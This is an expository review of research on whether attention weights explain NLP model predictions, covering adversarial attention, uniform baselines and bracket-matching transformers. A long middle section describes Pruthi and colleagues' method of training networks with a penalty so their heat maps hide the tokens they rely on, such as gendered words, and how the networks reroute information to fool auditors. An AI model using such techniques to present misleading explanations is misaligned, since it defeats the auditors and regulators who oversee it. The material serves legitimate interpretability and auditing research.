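The third test used the weights to guide a simpler model, which processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours, and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. On all four datasets, this model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself (the learned weights scored 0.699 on Diabetes). It usually did much worse with weights from an adversary, a network trained to attend differently. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were worse than uniform ones.

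Anemia is the exception, scoring 0.931 with the original weights and 0.932 with the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a skewed dataset and a handful of telltale words that are hard for even an adversary to avoid. They add that the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original on Anemia, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That difference is small compared with the large gap in the scores.

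The guide test shows that trained weights aren't arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter also use it as a condition for faithfulness in their conference slides, which is less convincing because the supplied weights come from a network that has read the whole text. For example, a BiLSTM could put all its weight on "the" in positive reviews and on "and" in negative ones. The word-by-word model would quickly learn to associate each word with its label and would match the BiLSTM's predictions perfectly, even though the heat maps would highlight nothing of interest.

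### The trained adversary

The fourth test answers the complaint about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network, attention layer included, to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. For each input, with a for the adversary and b for the original, the training loss is

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a‖α_b)

The first term penalises changes in the prediction, and the second rewards distance between the two sets of attention weights. A larger λ puts more emphasis on distance. The adversary must use the same parameters for every input, so it is far more constrained than a search run separately on each one.

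The results differ a lot between datasets. The divergences here are averages over the test set, and the highest possible value is about 0.69:

| λ | Diabetes: F1 | Diabetes: divergence | IMDb: F1 | IMDb: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.779 | 0.098 | 0.906 | 0.043 |
| 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.906 | 0.059 |
| 0.0005 | 0.759 | 0.494 | 0.905 | 0.141 |
| 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.905 | 0.615 |
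| 0.005 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.888 | 0.691 |

On IMDb, an adversary can get most of the way to the maximum divergence in attention and still classify as well as the original network, which had an F1 of 0.902. On Diabetes, a comparable divergence lowers F1 below what uniform attention achieves. Attention is even easier to manipulate on SST than on IMDb, with the divergence reaching 0.624 at an F1 of 0.819, only slightly below the original network's F1.

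Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but that the earlier method, which searched on individual inputs, greatly exaggerated how easy. In an IMDb example containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the earlier method moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. Even so, the IMDb figures fit the claim that attention is not explanation rather better than they fit the claim in Wiegreffe and Pinter's own title.

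However, the trained adversary's hidden states may differ from the original's, as well as its attention weights. For example, its encoder could store the information about "brilliant" in the state at "and", and its attention layer could then use that state. The adversary's weights would then correctly show which states it used, and the original's weights could be just as correct for the original. The experiment proves that similar predictions don't determine the weights, but it doesn't establish whether either network's weights are faithful to that network.

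### Attention over one text and over two

Vashishth and colleagues thought that the dispute had concentrated on the wrong tasks. In a network that classifies a single text, the attention layer computes the score of hidden state h_i as

score_i = cᵀ tanh(W h_i + b)

where W, b and c are fixed once training ends. Nothing outside h_i affects this score. They argue that such a layer is really a gate, a component that scales each state up or down by a factor computed from that state, and that its weights therefore don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. When a task involves two texts, such as a story and a question, the score also depends on the other text and the argument no longer applies.

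In their measurements, using uniform attention during both training and testing lowered accuracy by at most 1 point for single-text classifiers of the standard recurrent design, but by 44 to 50 points for recurrent networks on the three bAbI tasks. With ordinary attention, the bAbI networks had reached 93% to 99% accuracy, far above Jain and Wallace's networks on tasks 2 and 3, so the two sets of networks evidently differed.

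The step from "gate" to "not an explanation" is weak, because a gate that shuts out a word affects the prediction. The 6.3-point loss on IMDb suggests that this one did. The large losses on two-text tasks also have a simpler cause. In the basic two-text design, the final classifier receives a weighted sum of hidden states from only one of the texts, and the other text can influence the answer only through the attention weights. Uniform attention therefore hides that other text from the classifier completely. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, which is about chance level for choosing among three relations between two sentences. This drop proves that the network needs attention, but not that the heat map picks out the right words.

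In a small human evaluation, Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction, for 100 samples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. On bAbI, the annotators judged the words relevant in 98.5% of the samples with the original weights. After shuffling, only 24% of the model's answers on bAbI were correct, compared with 84% on IMDb. Annotators' approval normally shows only that an explanation is plausible, but bAbI stories follow a known rule, so here it is also a rough check against the gold positions.

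The gate argument doesn't apply to the self-attention used in transformers, because the query comes from the reading position and so varies with the input. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in transformers, performance dropped substantially, even on single-text classification. The distinction is less clear for very small models. If a one-layer transformer classifies a string from a fixed summary token at the start, the query at that token is the same for every string, so the layer scores each source position much as the single-text networks did.

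### Later assessments

In 2020 the four disputants wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* together (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020). They say attention heat maps over words are misleading when the underlying vectors already mix those words, and they propose a workaround. One network scores the words, by attention or any other method, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring part of the text, for example 20% of it. A separate classifier then trains and predicts on that part alone. The excerpt is a faithful explanation in the sense that the classifier received no other words, and this holds even if the attention scores that selected it were unfaithful to the first network. The excerpt doesn't show what the classifier did with those words.

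Wiegreffe and Pinter's summary for general readers, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), stresses that attention was a more faithful explanation on some tasks and datasets than on others, and cautions against any general verdict. In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the later literature and found its results hard to combine, since most papers tested one or two tasks they had chosen themselves, with different architectures. They cite a paper that supports the objection to detached weights by arguing that a network with manipulated attention doesn't count as a trained model at all. They also note that researchers had since criticized the correlation test, the one point on which both sides had agreed. In their view, how to evaluate faithfulness was still an open question.

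The debate remains open. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) describe it as ongoing in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and notes that the original studies mostly covered classifiers. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, consider it resolved and conclude that attention is a partial but valuable signal, provided that researchers test it by intervening on the network. Their position is sensible, but they wrongly credit Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with arguing that causal intervention is necessary. That paper's tests instead retrain networks and compare them.

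### The four tests on tasks with gold positions

Knowing the gold positions helps least with the uniform baseline. A transformer could reverse a sequence under uniform attention, even though each output needs one particular token. A feed-forward layer can first write every token into a separate entry for its position, so that D at position 4 and D at position 1 have different entries. A uniform average over four positions then holds 0.25 in each of the four entries in use, and a later feed-forward layer at position 1 can read only the entries that belong to position 4. We therefore have to train a transformer to find out whether it needs selective attention.

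Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, ran a close counterpart of the uniform baseline. They replaced a transformer's attention weights with random numbers that stayed the same for every input, and trained the rest of the network:

| Task | Standard transformer | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether 40 round brackets match | 95.80% | 96.17% |
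| Modular addition | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieving the value paired with a given key | 100% | 11.24% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 48.58% |

Judging whether round brackets are balanced is a poor test case for attention as explanation by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, while retrieval is a good one. However, the standard transformer may still rely on its attention weights for brackets even though another network doesn't need to. The bracket task is also easy, because a running count can solve it. Predicting the type of the next closing bracket may depend more on selective attention.

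In another variant, Dong and colleagues froze only the query and key matrices at their random initial values. The network still reached 97.01% on retrieval, because training changed the vectors entering those matrices, and so changed the attention weights. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), transformers solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly with only their input and output embeddings trained, and their attention patterns resembled those of fully trained models. These results strengthen the objection to detached weights, because the trained parameters that shape a transformer's attention weights may lie well outside the attention layer.

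Gold positions make the comparison across seeds more informative, because a researcher can distinguish networks that disagree about the gold position from networks that only spread the small remainder of their attention differently. They also make the guide test almost redundant, because a researcher can measure the attention mass on the gold positions directly instead of training a second model to find out whether the weights are useful. A scheme like the one with "the" and "and" would show up as a low mass on those positions.

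The trained-adversary test benefits most from synthetic tasks. On IMDb, nobody can tell which of two heat maps highlights the wrong words. Zhou and colleagues get round this in natural data by randomising the labels and then planting a shortcut that any sufficiently accurate classifier has to use. When the task is to reverse random tokens, a model already has to use the last token to predict the first output reliably, because the other tokens carry no information about that output. If an adversary does so with almost no attention mass on the last token, the token's identity must have reached the output by some other route, and a heat map that omits it is wrong about which token mattered. This doesn't show that the original network's heat map is faithful, even if it puts 0.94 on the gold position.

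## Models trained to attend to the wrong tokens

Pruthi and colleagues identified tokens that a network needed for its predictions and penalised the network during training for attending to them. Most of the networks were about as accurate as without the penalty, but their attention heat maps no longer highlighted the tokens that mattered. Three of the tasks were synthetic, so the positions of the needed tokens are known exactly for those tasks.

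Other researchers had used attention to words like "she" and "he" to check whether a model that predicts occupations from biographies was biased. The practical worry was that if a company could train attention away from those words while the model went on using them, a regulator who inspected attention heat maps could approve a biased model.

### The attention penalty

Let the vector m contain a 1 for every penalised token and a 0 for every other token, and let α be the attention weights. The product αᵀm is then the attention mass on the penalised tokens. Pruthi and colleagues add this term to the ordinary training loss:

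R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a mass of 0.94 adds 2.81 to the loss, a mass of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a mass of 0.01 adds 0.01.

Transformers have many heads, and one option is to average the penalty over the set of heads H:

R = −(λ / |H|) Σ_h log(1 − α_hᵀm)

An average can let a single head off lightly. If one head out of 12 has a mass of 0.9 and the others have none, the averaged penalty at λ = 1 is 0.19, although that head alone would incur 2.30. An auditor who went through the heads one by one would notice it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also tried penalising only the head with the most mass, which is the head with the lowest logarithm:

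R = −λ · min_h log(1 − α_hᵀm)

Jain and Wallace edited the attention weights of a trained network, which would never have produced the edited weights itself. A network trained with the penalty computes its misleading weights from its own parameters, even on inputs outside its training data, so an auditor who ran the model would see them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary also computes its own weights, but its loss rewards any departure from the original weights, whereas this penalty applies only to the weights on chosen tokens.

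### Flipping, copying and reversal

The synthetic tasks were bigram flipping (swapping neighbouring tokens), copying and reversal. For each, Pruthi and colleagues generated 100,000 random training sequences of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, plus 100,000 new sequences for testing. They penalised attention to the gold position, which changes from one output token to the next.

The networks were recurrent. A bidirectional GRU read the input and a second GRU wrote the output, attending to the first network's hidden states at every step. For comparison, Pruthi and colleagues trained the same design with uniform attention and with no attention at all, so that the second GRU had only a single hidden state of the first to work from. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs:

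| Attention | Flipping: accuracy | Flipping: gold mass | Copying: accuracy | Copying: gold mass | Reversal: accuracy | Reversal: gold mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (λ = 0) | 100.0 | 94.5 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Penalised, λ = 0.1 | 99.9 | 24.4 | 100.0 | 27.3 | 100.0 | 27.6 |
| Penalised, λ = 1 | 99.8 | 0.03 | 92.9 | 0.02 | 99.8 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 97.8 | 5.2 | 93.8 | 5.2 | 88.1 | 4.7 |
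| None | 96.4 | 0 | 84.1 | 0 | 84.1 | 0 |

At λ = 1 the gold positions received at most 0.03% of the attention, less than a hundredth of their share under uniform attention. Accuracy on flipping and reversal barely changed. Because the input was random, these networks must still have used the gold tokens, so their heat maps misrepresent which tokens mattered.

The weaker penalty left about a quarter of the mass in place, probably because removing the rest would have lowered the penalty only slightly. At λ = 0.1, reducing the mass in reversal from 94.1% to 27.6% cuts the penalty from 0.28 to 0.03.

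Copying lost seven points of accuracy at λ = 1, evidently because training was unstable in some runs. Hiding the gold positions doesn't seem to be inherently harder for copying than for other tasks. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, reran the experiments with the original code and random seeds and got 99.9% accuracy on copying with a gold mass of 0.014%. They also obtained the original results for each run, which had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, at least one of the original five runs must have scored below 84%.

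The replication confirmed the other main results on these tasks, with accuracies of 99.6% on flipping and 99.9% on reversal at λ = 1. Results for the comparison networks were less consistent. With uniform attention, copying accuracy was only 79.3%, against 93.8% in the original, which put it below the network without attention. In both papers, though, the penalised networks usually beat both comparisons. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that attention helps these networks learn in ways beyond aligning outputs with inputs. In preliminary experiments, they also found a few penalised networks that still beat the no-attention baseline with attention switched off at test time.

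Networks without any attention scored between 84% and 96%, whereas guessing among 1,000 tokens would be right 0.1% of the time. A GRU can evidently store most of a sequence of up to 32 tokens in one hidden state. The penalised networks therefore started with a good alternative route for the information and only had to improve on it. A transformer has no such recurrent route.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the penalty on English-to-German translation, where they had to estimate the gold positions with a word-alignment program. At λ = 1, the estimated gold mass fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell substantially, from 24.4 to 20.6. The score was still higher than with uniform attention (18.5) or no attention (14.9).

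### BERT and the text classifiers

The evidence on transformers comes from BERT, a pretrained model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, on four classification tasks:

- Telling physicians from surgeons in biographies, with gendered words penalised.
- Identifying gender in Wikipedia biographies whose labels depend only on the pronouns, with the pronouns penalised.
- Judging the sentiment of a film review followed by a random sentence from Wikipedia, with the entire review penalised.
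- Predicting admission to graduate school from a reference letter, with the applicant's rank and percentile penalised.

BERT classifies a text from a summary token at the start. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between penalised and other tokens in every layer, so that pronouns, for example, could not pass information to the words around them. Only the summary token could attend to both groups, and no other token could attend to it. The results below are for the penalty on the worst head, again in percent:

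| Task | Accuracy without the penalised tokens | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Mass in worst head, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Mass in worst head, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | below 0.001 |
| Gender | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.8 | below 0.0001 |
| Sentiment | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.2 | below 0.001 |
| Reference letters | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 75.9 | below 0.01 |

The gender and sentiment rows are the most convincing, because removing the penalised tokens lowers accuracy by 27 and 40 points. In the other two tasks the drop is small, and the model could do fairly well on the remaining words. Pruthi and colleagues considered only the versions saved during training whose accuracy was within 2% of the original, and chose the one with the least attention on the penalised tokens. This favours small accuracy losses but doesn't weaken a claim that such models exist.

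The BERT result is weaker than the table suggests. Habacker and colleagues learned from the original team that the penalty applied only to the summary token's attention in the last layer. In the 11 layers below, the summary token could attend to the pronouns without penalty and keep the information in its residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that the last layer's weights can omit the decisive tokens, but not that a transformer can use a token that receives almost no weight in any layer. An auditor who checked the lower layers might well have found attention to the pronouns there.

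The smaller classifiers behaved like BERT except on the sentiment task. Pruthi and colleagues tested a BiLSTM with attention and an embedding model, which applies attention directly to word vectors that carry no information from the surrounding words. At λ = 1, the BiLSTM's accuracy on sentiment fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and the embedding model's fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that these models had too few parameters.

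Habacker and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the size of the word vectors, but it didn't help. They suggest that on the other tasks a model can switch to substitute clues, such as gendered first names, whereas in the film-review task everything relevant is in the penalised review. That can't be the whole explanation, since the embedding model scored 99.2% on gender under the penalty but only 66.8% without the pronouns. The number of words involved may also matter. To offset low weights on pronouns, the embedding model has to adjust only a handful of word vectors, but for film reviews it would have to adjust the vector of every word that expresses an opinion. The BiLSTM's result is harder to explain, because its recurrent connections could have carried the sentiment into the Wikipedia sentence.

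Habacker and colleagues also reimplemented the BERT experiment. In their version, accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 91.1% to 86.0% under the worst-head penalty, although they had found no loss when they ran the original code. They attributed the difference to training settings but did not confirm this.

### How the networks stayed accurate

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which a network can keep its accuracy with little attention on the decisive tokens.

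In recurrent networks, information can move to other positions before the attention layer reads it. The penalised BiLSTM for gender identification still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly after its remaining attention on pronouns was set to exactly zero, so the hidden states at other words must have contained the pronouns' information. The embedding model cannot move information between positions before attention, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance.

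The heat maps from the synthetic tasks fit this account. In some penalised networks, attention fell one or two positions away from the gold alignment, as if each output drew on a token near the one it needed. In others, all the attention went to the first hidden state, so they resembled the network without attention. Networks that differed only in their random seed could develop different patterns.

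The embedding model instead made the vectors of the penalised words larger. Suppose a head averages two positions whose value vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the weights become 0.01 and 0.99 while the first value grows to 90, the result is still 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.9. The rest of the network receives the same number, but the heat map now shows almost all the weight on a position that contributes nothing. The vectors of gendered words grew considerably during training in the embedding model but not in the BiLSTM, presumably because the BiLSTM didn't need larger vectors.

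When information moves to a neighbouring state, the attention weights can still show which hidden states the network used, but not which words it relied on. The weights are misleading even about the states when a vector grows, because a position with a weight of 0.01 contributes nearly all of the sum.

### The human study

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether their heat maps would fool people. They showed three graduate students predictions from BiLSTMs that classified people as physicians or surgeons. The students saw 50 examples with each of three kinds of heat map, which came from ordinary attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, and the penalty. For each example, they said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how much the highlighted words determined the predictions.

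| Heat map | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Attention penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

The adversary's heat maps also hid the gendered words, but in most examples they put all the weight on a single uninformative token, and the students didn't find them credible. The penalty leaves attention on words such as "medicine", which look like sensible reasons for the prediction.

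The study had only three participants, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Habacker and colleagues left it out of their replication because they thought so small a sample added nothing. The students agreed almost perfectly with one another, but that doesn't make their answers correct. A BiLSTM without access to gendered words still reached 93.3% on this task, compared with 96.4% for one that had them, so gender may have made no difference to many of the predictions, and nobody established which ones. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, human judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness. That suits this study reasonably well, since its purpose was to find out whether unfaithful heat maps could be plausible.

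### What the penalty implies about ordinary networks

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that a network trained with a changed objective, to hide its reliance on certain tokens, is no longer the standard network whose attention people wanted to interpret, so its heat maps can't show whether the standard network's are faithful. In their view, the experiment works only as a criticism of the earlier approach of editing the weights directly.

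They are right about the inference from penalised networks to ordinary ones. On the synthetic tasks, the ordinary networks put between 94% and 99% of their attention on the gold positions. These networks had the same recurrent connections and could have read from a neighbouring state just as well, but without the penalty they didn't. The results at λ = 0 are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use attention, although agreement with the gold positions shows only that the heat maps are plausible.

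Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among several that refute an explanation method with a counterexample. They consider this trend unproductive because they doubt that any explanation can be strictly faithful. They also point out that many of these refutations assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The penalised networks are good evidence against that assumption, since networks with nearly identical accuracy attended in quite different ways depending on the seed. But the case against the penalised heat maps on flipping, copying and reversal doesn't depend on the assumption, because it compares the heat maps with the gold positions rather than with a second network.

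The conclusion of *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* is more careful than its title. Pruthi and colleagues say that even if ordinary attention weights are informative, using them requires knowing the model's training objective. This seriously restricts auditors, because the developer controls the objective and may not disclose it.

The problem can arise even when a developer is honest. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, describe several methods that try to make a model fairer by acting on its attention, including one that penalises unequal attention to words for different demographic groups. They warn that such constraints don't generally guarantee fair predictions in a standard transformer. This is because, as the penalty experiments show, training can satisfy a constraint on the weights while the information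 reaches the output by another route.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee informative attention either. Wen and colleagues found misleading attention patterns in some transformers trained normally to copy bracket strings, including a four-layer model with over 96% accuracy. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), a one-layer transformer put much of its attention on a start token even where the head contributed very little.

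### Transformers on synthetic tasks

As of 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the penalty experiment with transformers on flipping, copying or reversal. Nobody seems to have tested a defence against such a penalty in that setting either.

A transformer could in principle solve such a task without any position attending to its own gold position. In the earlier example of reversing A B C D, each position could attend to its neighbour in the first layer, so that positions 1 to 4 receive B, A, D and C. In the second layer, positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 could then attend to positions 3, 4, 1 and 2, which gives the correct output, D C B A. The penalty would be zero in both layers. However, both attention patterns are visible, so anyone who followed them through the two layers could trace each output back to the right token.

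A model with a single attention layer can't take this detour. Enlarging the value vectors isn't a simple fix either, because in reversal every source token is the right answer for one output and a distraction for the others. If D's value vector were 90 times larger, it would help at output 1 but could outweigh C at output 2. If all the vectors grew equally, the gold token would gain nothing on its competitors. A network could give each position its own entries in the value vector and amplify a very faint signal in a later layer, but it is an open question whether training would find this solution. The embedding model's success on pronouns therefore doesn't carry over to a one-layer transformer that copies or reverses.

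In the closest recent experiment, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on several algorithmic tasks without any penalty, as reported in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. On copying and reversal, the networks learned clear attention patterns that matched the task. The main experiments used a task in which each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17. The network had one layer and one head, and used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so its weights can be negative and don't add up to 1. By the end of training, about 80% of the total absolute attention weight fell on the positions the task requires.

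Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention weights on the required positions by 0.2 or 0.5 during training, and the network, a small transformer, took much longer to learn the task. This experiment differs from the penalty because nothing rewarded the network for attending elsewhere, and it could compensate by producing larger attention weights.

Most work on defences has addressed other threats. *SEAT* (2022) presents a form of attention that varies less with the random seed and with small changes to the input, with almost no loss of accuracy. This stability protects against accidental changes, but it does not address a developer who changes the training objective by adding a penalty.

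Dong and Quan change the architecture so that information can't go around the attention weights. They remove the trained matrices that produce queries, keys and value vectors, and the residual connection that normally carries each position's vector past the attention step. They also add a training term that discourages the attention given to a sensitive feature, such as gender, from changing with that feature's value. They tested the design on a small synthetic dataset with three yes-or-no features. The outcome depended on two of them, and the third, sensitive feature was only correlated with one of those two. The added term reduced the sensitive feature's average effect on predictions from 0.0085 to zero, but the effect was already tiny without it. The design is also for rows of a table, not sequences. They apply the term only to the first layer because each position in deeper layers already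 mixes all the features, so the weights no longer correspond to single features.

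## Whether a task's correct algorithm determines the attention pattern

Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve a bracket-matching task with attention that looks nothing like a stack, and most of the transformers they trained had attention of that kind. People often expect a network that solves a task to attend the way their own method would. For brackets, that means a stack-like pattern, because the most recent unclosed opening bracket determines the type of the next closing bracket. Experiments in 2020 and a mathematical construction in 2021 had earlier supported this expectation.

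### The stack-like expectation

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained transformers with two layers and four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. At every position, the network had to list all the brackets that could legally come next. They trained one version with a start token before each string and one without.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared second-layer attention with a stack at every closing bracket that left another bracket open. They counted the attention on a string as compatible with a stack if, at each of these closing brackets, at least one head gave its largest weight to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Compatibility was perfect at training lengths when the start token was included. Without it, compatibility on strings with two bracket types was almost zero, even at lengths where the network's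 accuracy was close to perfect.

The evidence for the stack-like pattern therefore included an exception from the beginning, but the exceptional network had learned a procedure that failed on longer strings. On strings of 76 to 100 brackets, it got every position right in 14.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the network with the start token. A network that solved the task properly might still show the expected pattern.

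Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) gave this hope a theoretical basis in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. They designed a two-layer transformer that generates bracket strings up to any chosen maximum depth. The first layer uses uniform attention to average over the string so far, counting opening brackets as +1 and closing brackets as −1. The average at position i is the depth divided by i, and a feed-forward network converts this into a vector that encodes the depth. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the reading position. In ([], for example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The third position therefore attends to the round bracket, which is the most recent opening bracket with depth 1, so the next closing bracket must be round.

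Yao and colleagues think this design explains the pattern in the 2020 experiments. But a design proves only that such a network can exist, not that training will produce it. They also give a second design for the same strings, with one more layer than the maximum depth, in which each bracket attends to its nearest unmatched neighbours and matching pairs drop out from the inside outwards. The two designs have quite different attention patterns, so the theory doesn't determine a single pattern.

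### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues asked what attention patterns a two-layer transformer must have to predict brackets optimally at every length. They assumed a minimal first layer, whose output for a bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. This restriction strengthens their result, because a less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions.

Let x_o be the first layer's output for an opening bracket and x_c its output for the matching closing bracket. Let x_r and x_s be its outputs for any two closing brackets that leave something open, and let W_K and W_Q be the matrices that produce the second layer's keys and queries. The balance condition is

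(x_o − x_c)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (x_r − x_s) = 0

The score of an opening bracket minus the score of its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a constant difference between scores gives a constant ratio between weights. If one closing bracket gives an opening bracket twice as much weight as its partner, every other closing bracket that attends to the pair must do the same. The ratio can take any value, and the pair's total weight can vary freely. In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues call this a very weak constraint on attention patterns.

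The ratio of the two attention weights matters because a closed pair of brackets doesn't affect which bracket comes next, so its two contributions should cancel. Suppose the opening bracket has weight 0.2 and value vector v, and the closing bracket has weight 0.1 and value vector −2v. The pair then adds 0.2v − 0.2v = 0. If both weights were 0.1 at another reading position, the pair would add 0.1v − 0.2v = −0.1v, which would interfere with the prediction.

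To prove that an optimal network must satisfy the condition, Wen and colleagues borrow an idea from the pumping lemma, a standard result about strings that stay valid when part of them repeats. They take two prefixes that end in the same closing bracket at the same depth. The most recent unclosed bracket is round in one prefix and square in the other. They insert β matching pairs into each. This doesn't change the correct closing bracket for either prefix, but it changes the attention sum at the last position from v to v + βS, where S is the contribution of one pair. The network then rescales this sum to a fixed length.

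Suppose v is (1, 0) for the prefix with the round bracket and (0, 1) for the prefix with the square bracket, and S is (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs, the sums are (101, 100) and (100, 101). Rescaled to length 1, they are about (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711). As β grows, the difference shrinks towards zero and the network makes the same prediction for both prefixes, so at least one prediction is wrong. Only S = 0 avoids this. If every bracket's own contribution is nonzero, S can be 0 for all closing brackets only if the ratio of the pair's weights stays constant, which is the balance condition.

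Wen and colleagues also prove a converse result that, for suitable first-layer outputs, balanced attention is enough for an optimal network if the value vectors fit the attention and a six-layer feed-forward network processes the result.

### Brackets with uniform attention

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because all its scores are equal, so a two-layer transformer can generate bracket strings of any length with uniform attention in both layers. It needs a start token and a mask over later positions, but no position encoding. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with uniform attention, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

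The simplest case has one bracket type. The start token counts as 0, an opening bracket as +1 and a closing bracket as −1. The average is (0 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.25 for `(()` and (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 for `()`. A closing bracket is legal whenever the average is positive. Without the start token, `(` and `((` would both average 1, so the network could not distinguish depth 1 from depth 2.

With two bracket types, the network can keep a separate entry for each combination of type and depth. The string `([()` has five positions, including the start token. The entries for a round bracket at depth 1 and a square bracket at depth 2 are both 1/5, and the entry for a round bracket at depth 3 is 0 because that pair has closed. The feed-forward network then finds the deepest nonzero entry, which is for the square bracket, so the next closing bracket must be square. The attention head only gathers information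 here, whereas in a stack-like solution it would pick out the right bracket itself.

The claim about strings of any length depends on where the transformer rescales its vectors. If a string has one unclosed bracket and 99 closed pairs, the average is 1/200. The transformer in the proof can still use this small value because it rescales the attention output before adding it to the reading position's own vector. The standard GPT design rescales after adding, so the signal fades as strings get longer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their sufficiency result fails for that design, although similar balance conditions remain necessary.

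The theory also covers networks that are only nearly optimal. In such a network, the contribution of a closed pair has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N for strings of length N. But the theorem requires a very low training loss, because even the rarest string must get an almost perfect prediction. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and an equal chance of opening or closing a bracket, the shortest strings the theorem covers have length 33, and the loss there has to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Ordinary training runs don't come close to that, so the theorem suggests how trained networks might behave but doesn't guarantee it.

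### Attention in trained transformers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours the stack-like attention pattern even if many others can solve the task. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All of the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention was usually not stack-like. It varied with the random seed and with whether the network received position encodings.

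To measure these differences, they summed the squared differences between corresponding cells of two attention patterns. If two networks put all the weight in a row on different positions, that row adds 1² + 1² = 2. The averages were:

| Training data | Standard first layer, position encoding | Standard first layer, no position encoding | Minimal first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete strings | 2.20 | 2.27 | 0.24 |
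| Prefixes of strings | 11.92 | 14.51 | 0.34 |

The figures for complete strings come from 40 random seeds and a single 16-bracket input. Purely random patterns differed by 2.85 on that input. The values of 2.20 and 2.27 are close to this, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the networks attended very differently.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because random patterns spread their weight over many positions, so no single cell differs by much. Two networks with sharp attention could differ by around 30 over 16 rows, and trained networks did differ by 11.92 and 14.51, far more than 2.85. A difference of 2.20 could come from complete disagreement in one row or small disagreements everywhere. The heat maps are better evidence, since they show networks of similar accuracy attending to visibly different brackets.

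Wen and colleagues' most awkward result comes from networks with a minimal first layer. Their theorem proves that many attention patterns are possible in this setting, yet networks trained from different seeds ended up with nearly the same one. They suspect that restricting the first layer steers training towards similar solutions. But other learning rates and other ways of encoding type and depth produced different patterns, most of which were not stack-like either. Training therefore seems to favour particular patterns in this setting, but not reliably the expected one.

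In three-layer networks with the same two bracket types and depth limit, the average difference between seeds was 0.07 in the first layer, 5.07 in the second and 24.06 in the third. First-layer attention was close to uniform, as in Yao and colleagues' depth-counting layer. This only weakly supports their design, because attention could also look uniform if the layer had learned nothing.

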